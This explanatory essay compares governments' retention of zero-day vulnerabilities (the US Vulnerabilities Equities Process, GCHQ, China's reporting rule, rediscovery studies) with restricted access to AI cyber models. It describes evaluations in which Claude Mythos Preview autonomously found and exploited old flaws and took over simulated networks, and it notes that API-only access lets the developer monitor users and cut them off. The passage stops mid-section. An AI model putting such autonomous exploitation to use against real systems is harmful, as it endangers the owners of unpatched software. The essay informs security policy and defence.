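# Lessons from government retention of zero-day vulnerabilities for restricted access to AI cyber models

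## Zero-days, exploits and restricted cyber models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Intelligence agencies look for such flaws. When an agency finds one that the product's maker has missed, its government can tell the maker, who can then repair the product for everyone, or say nothing and use the flaw for spying or attack. Since April 2026, AI developers have faced a choice that looks similar, because some of their models can find vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them, and somebody has to decide who may use these models. A restricted cyber model is an AI model with strong hacking ability that its developer offers only to selected users.

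Governments have decades of experience, some of it painful, with keeping software flaws secret, while restricted cyber models are only months old. Whether that experience applies to the models depends on how similar they are to secret flaws, and judging the similarity requires knowing how people find, use and repair flaws.

### One flaw from start to finish

In November 2008 the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many servers, added code to check messages sent to a file server. The code copied part of each message into a fixed-size space in memory without making sure it would fit. An attacker could send a message that was too long, overwrite the neighbouring memory and, with enough skill, take over the machine.

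The flaw stayed in FreeBSD for 17 years. Throughout that time it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and for which no patch (a repair to the code) exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it, which is zero. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define the term as "undiscovered" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, while Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) defines it by what the software's developers know. The second definition is more useful here because a flaw that a spy agency has secretly used for years is still a zero-day if the developers don't know about it.

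Carlini's team works at Anthropic, an American AI developer. In March 2026 the team gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, the FreeBSD code and a short instruction to look for vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. An exploit is code or a method that makes practical use of a vulnerability. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model had found the flaw and written a complete exploit for it, with no human help after the opening request. FreeBSD has a standard protection that should have stopped this kind of attack, and Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the flaw for that reason. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not cover this code.

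Anthropic reported the flaw on 19 March, and FreeBSD acknowledged the report the same day, according to Anthropic's public file on the case, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, wrote the fix on 24 March, adding a single check on the length of the message. In a public warning released with the patch a day later, FreeBSD (2026) listed every supported version as affected and told owners to upgrade and restart their machines. The warning is inconsistent about whether an attacker must log in first. FreeBSD wrote in one passage that no login was needed, and in another that the danger came from an "authenticated user". Both markj and Carlini's team described the flaw as one that an attacker could use without logging in, which is the more serious reading.

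Once FreeBSD had published its warning, the flaw became an n-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known but not yet patched everywhere. It remains one until every owner has installed the update, an interval that Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the patch gap in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They argue that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. That comparison used to take experts weeks. Of 25 n-days that the security firm Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread using the leaked American exploit EternalBlue, came 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

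Owners got used to having those weeks. Microsoft's update management service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview published fixes for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour. Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release that contained the fix. As the researchers note, an exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid notice.

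FreeBSD's six days from report to patch are also far from typical. Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers and knew of 629 that had a patch. The gap is wide, even though some of the reports were recent and some may be mistaken. A flaw that the maker knows about but has not yet repaired does not fully fit either definition. It is no longer strictly a zero-day, and the public has not heard of it, but the people who run the software are as exposed as before.

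### Why governments keep some flaws secret

Disclosure means telling the maker, and later the public, about a vulnerability so that it can be fixed. Finders commonly give the maker a deadline before they publish. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets this deadline at 90 days, and from January 2027 at 30 days for the most serious flaws. Retention is a government's decision to keep a vulnerability secret for its own use.

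Retaining zero-days appeals to governments because an exploit for one can work even against a careful target who installs every update, while an exploit for an n-day fails once the machine has the patch. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes the official version of this argument from Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, who said a government may need some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked."

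When a government keeps a vulnerability secret, its own citizens remain exposed to it. Buchanan, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, points out that governments everywhere run the same operating systems, and that terrorists carry the same models of phone as everybody else. A flaw that lets an agency into a foreign ministry will usually let a foreign agency into a hospital at home. The government cannot quietly fix only the copies in its own country, because the patch would have to come from the maker, and once it is released, the foreign ministry can install it and any attacker can study it. The U.S. government acknowledges this problem in its *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which puts disclosure first unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

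American agencies ease this conflict with a principle called NOBUS, for "nobody but us", the judgement that only their own side can find or use a given flaw. If the judgement is right, keeping the flaw secret does the public little harm, because no one else will exploit it. Buchanan describes NOBUS as the American approach of several decades, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying service, sometimes names openly but more often follows without naming.

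But NOBUS is a guess about other people's abilities, and those change. Take the FreeBSD flaw. An agency that had come across it in, say, 2015 could have watched year after year go by without a repair and concluded, reasonably enough, that it was too well hidden for others to find. In 2026 a model found it in a few hours. (Whether anyone did hold it in the meantime is unknown, which is the usual situation with zero-days.)

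### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. The company had not trained it specifically for hacking; Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general gains in programming, reasoning and autonomy. They report that, when instructed by a user, it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, though the researchers doubted that anyone could build a working attack on it.

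The larger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, starting from the same flaws, succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, adds that nearly all of these successful attempts used the same two flaws, and that the test left out some of the browser's defences, including the barrier that normally confines an attack to the browser. Even so, Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws, while the older model could exploit only one, and not reliably.

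The model also lowered the skill needed to produce an exploit. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small and poorly protected companies. Mythos Preview failed on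 another AISI network, modelled on industrial control systems, but a newer version of the model later completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10.

At launch, the model had also failed to produce a working remote exploit for Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. In several thousand scans, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but its only working exploits required an existing account on the machine.

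In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel" of what Anthropic's model could do. Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms, and a tool that reports thousands of imaginary flaws alongside a few real ones still needs experts to sort them. Schneier and Lie added that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller models that anyone could use. By November, outside security firms working for Anthropic had checked 6,376 findings from its models and confirmed 94 per cent of them as real. This only partly answers the question about false alarms, because Anthropic chose which findings to send from nearly 38,000 candidates, putting the serious ones first. The confirmation rate for everything the models produce could be a good deal lower. Aisle's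 result is harder to dismiss, because it bears on how exclusive the model's abilities were.

Anthropic decided against general release. It says this was largely because of the model's hacking ability, and that its own safety policy did not require it. The same skills can find flaws to repair or to attack, and Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run but feared that attackers might gain first. So the company gave around 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, mostly developers and maintainers of important software, to let them start repairs before others had models as strong. By October 2026 it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals.

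Glasswing partners use the model by sending requests to a service that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. They did not receive the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model on their own computers. The developer can therefore monitor what partners do and cut off their access, but it could do neither to someone with a copy of the weights. Anthropic says that at launch it monitored partners for signs of misuse but did not block their requests.

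### An exploit and a model compared

An exploit works only on systems that share a particular flaw, whereas a model like Mythos Preview can write new exploits for other flaws. When FreeBSD patched a flaw in March 2026, it stopped one exploit on every machine whose owner installed the patch, but the model that had written the exploit was as capable as before. Because no patch can remove that capability, defenders can only repair the flaws the model would find, one after another, and try to do it faster than attackers can use them.

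Retained zero-days and restricted cyber models both give a few parties a capability whose value depends on others lacking it. A retained zero-day loses most of its value when the software's maker patches it, and keeping it secret protects nobody once a rival has found it too. Early access to a cyber model gives defenders a head start only until attackers have something as good. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says that restricting release "only buys time."

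A government that retains a flaw needs it to stay unpatched, whereas Glasswing's members have the model so that they can fix flaws. Restricted access shuts people out as retention does, but what the chosen users are supposed to do is closer to disclosure. That purpose is a matter of policy, however, and could change. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, observed that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself. On the day of the announcement, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so a private company was temporarily holding a stock of zero-days of the kind that intelligence agencies collect.

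To be useful, the comparison must help answer four practical questions. Who decides who may hold the capability, and whose interests count in that decision? How long does the advantage last before others catch up? How does the capability leak? What is it worth to its holders and to those who would buy or steal it?

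## How governments decide to disclose or keep a vulnerability

In the United States, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the product's maker must submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which a committee of federal agencies decides whether to disclose or retain it. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake. The current rules are in a charter that the U.S. Government published in November 2017. Britain's electronic spying agency has a similar procedure. China instead requires companies to report flaws to the state.

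### A flaw's way through the American process

If an NSA team had found the FreeBSD flaw in 2018, it would first have had to ask whether the process applied. Under the charter, a vulnerability must be newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as newly discovered if the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when the first version of the process took effect, even if the flaw itself is older. It counts as publicly known if the maker already knows about it. The FreeBSD flaw was almost ten years old by 2018, but it would have qualified because the government had only just found it and FreeBSD's developers did not know about it.

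The NSA would next have had to notify the secretariat of the process, describing the flaw, naming the affected products and recommending whether to disclose the flaw or keep it. Under the charter, this notice is due "as soon as practicable", so an agency can study a flaw for some time before any deadline starts to run.

The secretariat, which is part of the NSA, then has one business day to alert the other agencies. The agencies then have five business days to state whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they accept the recommendation. If they disagree, specialists from the agencies try to reach a consensus, and if they fail, the Equities Review Board votes.

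Ten departments and agencies have seats on that board: Defense (which includes the NSA and the military's Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), Justice (which includes the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, and the Office of Management and Budget. An official of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, directs the process, and the board normally meets monthly. Software makers and their customers have no seat, though some members have good reason to favour repair. The Treasury worries about banks, and the Energy Department about the power grid.

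The board's vote is preliminary. An agency with a stake in the case can contest it, and the dispute then moves up through the National Security Council's usual process for resolving disagreements between departments.

If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. An uncontested case could therefore take about two and a half working weeks from submission to disclosure. If the decision is to retain, the board reviews the flaw every year until it decides to disclose it, the flaw becomes public or somebody fixes it. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the hacking newsletter Zero Day, also describes a faster track. When an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw, it must tell the secretariat, and the members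 have one business day to decide whether to disclose.

The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies may use the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the government has never explained.

### How the process arose

In January 2008, President George W. Bush signed a cybersecurity directive that told several departments to plan together for using offensive capabilities to defend American systems. The planners noticed that the same flaw could matter to both attackers and defenders within the government, and recommended a procedure for handling such conflicts. *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schwartz and Knake, 2016) describes how a working group led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) then wrote the first version of the procedure, dated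 16 February 2010. Schwartz and Knake had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House.

The agencies had a written interagency procedure from 2010, but for about three years they mostly failed to follow it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, later told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that it did so by itself, without bringing cases to the National Security Council. In an earlier interview, which Schwartz and Knake quote, Daniel was less critical. He thought the agencies had probably been disclosing flaws by default but had not been telling each other about them regularly.

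Two embarrassments revived the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities. In 2013 the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified files. That December, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government generally get zero-days patched quickly, with rare and brief exceptions for high-priority intelligence. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it for spying. The government denied this and, to make its denial credible, revealed that it had a formal process that favoured telling makers about flaws.

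Daniel (2014) followed with *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website. It said there were "no hard and fast rules" but listed nine things he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed to withhold a flaw. Four concern the danger of keeping quiet: how widely critical systems and the wider economy use the product, how much risk the unpatched flaw creates, how much harm a hostile state or criminal gang could do with it, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. Three concern the need for the flaw: how badly the agencies want the intelligence, whether they could get it another way, and whether they could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. The last two are how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether anyone can patch it or otherwise reduce the danger.

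The question about other finders is the same as the NOBUS judgement. It is the hardest of the nine to answer because an agency can count the machines that run a product but cannot directly see what a rival has found.

In his post, Daniel said little about who decided or how. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, sued for the underlying documents and got heavily censored copies in 2015 and 2016. The 2017 charter was the first version that the government published voluntarily. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) welcomed it as the end of blanket secrecy that was no longer justified.

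### What the board weighs and what it never sees

The charter expands Daniel's list into four groups of considerations. The first group, on defense, covers how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how severe the damage could be, and whether a patch is likely. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work, including whether other means would work as well. The third and fourth cover the embarrassment the government would face with industry and with other countries, respectively, if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

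One defensive question officials must ask is whether enough people will install a patch to offset the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers. Models that can turn a patch into an exploit within an hour, as Mythos Preview did, increase that harm, which could be a reason to keep the flaw secret. But the same models also make it more likely that someone else will find the flaw, which is a reason to disclose it.

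The charter assigns no weights to these considerations. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who runs a security company, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for the risk. Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers run a faulty piece of code, but resellers and other manufacturers build the same code into medical devices, cash machines and industrial equipment, and nobody tracks how many of these products exist. She asked how the government could estimate the exposure if the maker cannot.

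Many flaws never come before the board, some for unremarkable reasons. A badly configured device does not count as a vulnerability, and flaws found through open, unclassified research need no review because the researchers will publish them anyway. The exclusions for secret agreements are more troubling. A company may sell an agency a flaw on condition that the agency keeps it secret, and a foreign government may share one on similar terms. Zero Day reports that such flaws are exempt, but the charter states only that partner agreements or sensitive operations may exclude a flaw from review, with the details in a classified annex. Agencies must still report each excluded flaw to the board's chair, and the members learn how many each agency has excluded.

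A seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when it hopes to sell the same flaw again. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other customers may already have, and the claim of "nobody but us" is weakest for such flaws. For that reason, Schwartz and Knake wanted to forbid non-disclosure agreements and require agencies to buy exclusive rights, including the right to disclose. Hennessey, a former NSA lawyer, objected in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy* (2016) that exclusive rights cost far more and would leave the government unable to obtain many tools. She preferred export controls, contract terms and tighter regulation of the market.

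The two sides had in mind a recent case from 2016, when the FBI paid for a tool to unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI did not submit the tool for review, saying it did not have enough information about the flaw. An agency can thus buy the use of a vulnerability without learning what it is, and then has nothing to give a review board. Similarly, a customer who pays for access to an AI model without receiving its weights can use a capability but cannot inspect it.

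The 2017 charter adopted several of Schwartz and Knake's proposals, including public criteria, a defined procedure and periodic review of retained flaws. It did not adopt their ban on non-disclosure agreements or move the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security. They had urged the move because the NSA was merging its defensive branch with its spying branch, but Hennessey thought it would be cosmetic, since Homeland Security had less expertise for the close cases. The charter is also not the executive order Schwartz and Knake had wanted, which would bind agencies more firmly than an agreement among them.

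The process therefore rests on policy, which a president can rewrite. Congress has written into law only the duty to report and a requirement to tell the intelligence committees about changes. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and former White House official, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default being reversed, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them.

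Even an administration that follows the policy has room to interpret it. After hackers published a set of NSA tools in 2016, the public learned that the agency had known about flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet without disclosing them. Many American companies used these products to protect their networks. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey (2016) judged that the NSA had probably not directly violated the president's policy but had almost certainly violated its intent. The best defence he could offer was that the agency may have been watching for signs that others knew about the Cisco flaw, so that it could warn the company if they did.

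### What the public numbers show

Since 2019, US law has required the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress a classified annual report on how many vulnerabilities agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed. A public appendix must state how many they disclosed and how many of those the makers then patched. The appendix for fiscal 2023, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is one page long. It reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities that year. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the other 10 were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered.

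It is unknown how many of the 39 disclosed vulnerabilities were patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that number. Hennessey points out that the government gives up an intelligence source when it discloses a flaw, and the public gains only if a patch follows, so disclosure without a patch is a net loss. Without the number patched, nobody can tell whether the disclosures did any good.

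The page also omits how many flaws the board reviewed, how many it kept and how many never reached it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the page, complained that the public does not know how many decisions were unanimous, how often the agencies that attack outvoted those that defend, or how many cases ended in an appeal. The reporting duty reaches back to 2018, but the appendix for 2023 was the only one available when Wyden released it in early 2025, and no later one appears to be publicly available. *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* (Thompson, 2021) had already concluded that the process had not lived up to its promise of transparency.

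The other official figure, which is older, is the NSA's statement that it discloses about 91 per cent of the flaws it finds. Hennessey explains that the remaining 9 per cent includes flaws that the maker patched first as well as those that the agency kept, so the share retained should be smaller than 9 per cent. The figure covers only flaws that went through review, and does not show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. It also counts all flaws equally. An agency that disclosed ninety minor flaws and kept nine that open the world's most common phones and routers would also report a disclosure rate of about 91 per cent.

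CyberScoop's *Expert* reported that Healey estimated the NSA's holdings at "several dozen" usable zero-days at a hacker conference in August 2016. This was far fewer than many people had assumed. In the published study, he estimated that the government added "probably only single digits" each year. He made this second estimate before the NSA tools leaked and based it on public statements and other indirect evidence, so it is an informed guess.

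If the earlier 91 per cent disclosure rate still held in 2023, the 29 new disclosures that year would imply that about three new flaws were withheld, which agrees with Healey. But the board also released 10 flaws that it had previously kept. At three a year, those 10 would be more than three years' worth of retentions, and the stock would have shrunk noticeably in 2023. If the stock instead held steady, the agencies must have kept at least 10 new flaws to replace them, and would have disclosed at most 74 per cent of new flaws at once. One year's figures cannot settle which is right, but they do show that the government had been holding at least 10 vulnerabilities from earlier years. The total remains secret, although officials could publish it without revealing any particular flaw.

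Knowing why the board changed its mind about those 10 would be just as helpful. Its reversals would be direct evidence of how often rivals discover the flaws that the United States keeps if the board had found other parties exploiting them, but not if the agencies had simply stopped needing them.

### Britain and China

Britain's electronic spying agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in November 2018. As in the American process, the default is to disclose a flaw, but GCHQ may keep it secret if there is an overriding intelligence reason. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If they cannot agree, the case goes to a board, whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, the branch of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend themselves. The centre's chief executive heads another committee that oversees the process.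 GCHQ reviews retained flaws at least once a year. The process does not cover flaws that an ally has already assessed and shared, or flaws in products that their makers no longer support.

Fewer departments take part regularly in Britain, because the process is based in the intelligence agencies and other ministries join when a case concerns them. But the defensive branch chairs the British process, and a watchdog outside GCHQ, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, reviews how it works. The American board has no equivalent. Schwartz and Knake had proposed that inspectors general and an independent privacy board audit the VEP, but the charter did not provide for this.

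British figures are even scarcer. Schwartz and Knake record that GCHQ announced 20 disclosures for the first quarter of 2016. The United States reported 39 for the whole of 2023, which is a lower rate, but the two figures are seven years apart and a single quarter may be unusual. Neither figure covers the vulnerabilities that the governments kept.

A Chinese regulation in force since September 2021 requires companies that make network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. It also restricts what researchers may publish before a patch is ready, and forbids them to give details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The American and British rules govern whether the state tells makers about flaws it has found, whereas the Chinese rule requires makers to tell the state about flaws that they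 or researchers have found. The state usually learns of these flaws before a patch exists, since few companies repair a serious flaw in two days.

The authorities have enforced this requirement. In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the program, as security researchers normally do. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

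Early reporting can help defence, because a government that knows about a flaw can protect its own networks while the maker works on a patch. But the regulation does not bar the ministry from sharing reports with China's intelligence services. Azure Forum's *Mandates for extensive vulnerability reporting undermine cybersecurity* sets out the general objections to such rules: every additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw may leak it, other governments with weaker security may copy the requirement, and a state that also hacks may be tempted to exploit the flaws reported to it.

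The rule also makes the NOBUS judgement harder for American officials. Once a company covered by the rule finds a flaw that the NSA is keeping, the Chinese state may learn of it without Chinese spies searching for it. American agencies have no comparable access. A cyber model that finds thousands of flaws in a few months would greatly increase the number of reports made under a 48-hour rule, and whoever ran the database would have most of those reports before the flaws were patched.

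### The dispute over retention

Some critics think governments should never keep a zero-day. Schwartz and Knake cite Bruce Schneier's 2014 position as an example of the view that the government should disclose every one immediately, whatever its intelligence value. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly urged governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. Hennessey describes people with this view as believing that so much of ordinary life and liberty depends on secure software that even weighing the interests case by case concedes too much. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepts that police and spies may have legitimate reasons to delay disclosure, but wants transparent rules for when they may do so.

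Schwartz and Knake also take a middle position. In their example, police can get information about a suspect only through an unknown flaw. It may be right for the police to keep that flaw until the investigation ends, but not indefinitely. Schwartz and Knake argue that agencies hold on to flaws largely because they have no replacements. Agencies should therefore start work on a replacement the day they decide to keep a flaw, and have enough money to find many more flaws than they need. They could then use each flaw briefly and disclose it before moving on to the next.

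The most hostile response came from two security specialists, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had worked for GCHQ. In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), they called the idea of using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it "mindbogglingly terrible". They wrote that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw. Exploitable flaws are hard to find, and turning one into an exploit that works reliably against modern defences is far harder, because it takes rare skills that more money cannot quickly supply.

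Disclosing a vulnerability after using it is also risky for US intelligence agencies. A careful target may have recorded all the traffic on its network. When Microsoft publishes a patch and describes the flaw, the target can search those recordings for signs that the flaw was exploited, identify which machines were hacked, and learn something about the agency's methods. Hacking has replaced more dangerous ways of gathering intelligence, such as sending a person to plant a listening device, so a rule that makes hacking harder may put lives at risk.

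Aitel and Tait saw little benefit in disclosure to offset these drawbacks. Removing one flaw from a large program leaves hackers plenty of others. They found no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese agencies were using the same flaws as American ones, so a patch might not protect anyone. Most intrusions do not involve zero-days. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have no such disclosure process, and software makers decide for themselves when to patch. They argued that the government could improve security more by working against phishing (deceptive messages used to steal passwords) or by developing general defences against exploits.

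Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* responds that the process exists to take account of people outside the intelligence agencies. American law limits what those agencies may do with information about Americans even when the limits are inconvenient, and a flaw left open in ordinary software affects millions of Americans. Police use of zero-days calls for even closer scrutiny because the police use them against people inside the country. A second Just Security article, *A Response to “The Tech”*, agrees with Tait that the government needs to address the reasons companies fail to patch, but denies that better defences elsewhere would make oversight of retained flaws unnecessary.

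To show that others do find the same flaws, Just Security cites Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. One of its zero-days was a flaw in the way Windows displayed shortcut icons. The article dates independent exploitation of that flaw to June 2010, which is not convincing, because what researchers found that month was Stuxnet itself. Zlob, a piece of criminal malware, is better evidence because it had used the same flaw in 2008. This case proves that overlap happens, but most of the disagreement is about how often. If two parties rarely find the same flaw, Aitel and Tait are right that a typical disclosure protects few people, but if overlap is common, every retained flaw endangers people in the government's own country.

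Their objection about scale looks weaker today. They warned that understanding "hundreds of vulnerabilities a year" would take an expert staff of thousands. The process led to 39 disclosures in 2023, so unless the board kept far more vulnerabilities than it released, it reviewed well under the hundreds they feared. The board may still judge badly, but not because it has too many cases to review.

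AI may produce a flood of vulnerabilities after all, and it also calls into question both sides' assumptions about how scarce exploits are. Aitel and Tait defended long retention because exploits take a long time to build and few people can build them. Mythos Preview wrote one overnight for engineers with no security training. Their argument still partly holds, because a working exploit needs further work before an agency would trust it in a delicate operation. But if exploits become easy to replace, agencies could more easily adopt Schwartz and Knake's cycle of brief use and quick disclosure, and they would lose their best excuse for holding a flaw for years. Rivals with access to the same models are also more likely to find a flaw that an agency is holding.

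In September 2026, Healey and Daniel (2026) called in *After the Flood* for changes to the process, which Daniel had once run, because they expected AI to uncover a large number of vulnerabilities. By then the government had announced Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of such flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts described the programme's promises as overblown.

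## How long a kept vulnerability stays secret

An agency that keeps a vulnerability is betting that nobody else will find it soon. When a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone already holds, specialists call it rediscovery, or a collision. The danger of retention depends largely on how often this happens, and Aitel and Tait disagreed with their critics about that. Neither side had good figures in 2016, but two research teams published some in 2017.

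### A private group's exploits

RAND, an American research institute, obtained the records of a private group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) calls the group BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its exploits, so Ablon and Bogart treat those exploits as a stand-in for what a capable state might hold. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

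By March 2016, fewer than half of the underlying flaws had become public. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from the day the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of a stock of vulnerabilities outsiders would discover in a given period. The median was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 5.76 per cent over a year. It was 40 per cent when they treated the whole 14 years as one period.

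Commentators usually quote the average life of 6.9 years and the yearly figure of 5.76 per cent together, but the two do not fit well. If exploits with an average life of 6.9 years disappeared at a steady rate, about 13.5 per cent of them would go each year, more than twice the published figure. The average life comes from a statistical model of the 127 exploits with usable dates, while the 5.76 per cent is a median, which a few very bad years would hardly change. Its standard deviation is 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median itself. For an official deciding about one newly found flaw, the more pessimistic lifespans are probably the better guide.

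Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, and open and closed source code, and found nothing that reliably predicted how long a flaw would last. With so few exploits, though, they could have missed a real difference. The source of an exploit made more difference. Those the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. This would be consistent with sellers offering the same flaw to several customers, the practice that makes non-disclosure agreements so troubling in the American process.

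Other estimates are lower than 6.9 years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average nearer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. A separate RAND study of public vulnerability records found that flaws in IT infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than flaws in other kinds of software.

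### Flaws that two people reported

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software makers' records of reported flaws. They counted how many of the flaws the makers had rated as serious were reported by at least two different people before a patch was published. People who report the same flaw before it is patched have probably each found it on their own.

| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
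|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phones) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The first version, published that July, relied on labels in Chrome's database, but many of the supposed duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. After the researchers checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. The researchers also withdrew a claim about the NSA, which they had reached by applying their rates to an outside estimate of the agency's stock of vulnerabilities and had included in the paper's summary. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is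 What You Get*, called the calculation a mistake, because nobody outside government has a systematic account of which flaws interest a spy agency.

The corrected rates are still rough. People stop reporting a flaw once its patch is public, so a maker that patches quickly leaves little time for a second report. Criminals and spies do not report the flaws they find. Records are also incomplete. Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records. Other errors inflate the rates, as when a bounty hunter resubmits a flaw under a false name to be paid twice. Herr and colleagues think their figures are, on balance, too low.

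### Why a government's own rate is unknown

After three months, outsiders had found 0.87 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the RAND stock, while second reporters had found 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws. The Chrome and Android rates are ten to twenty times higher, a difference too large to be due to chance.

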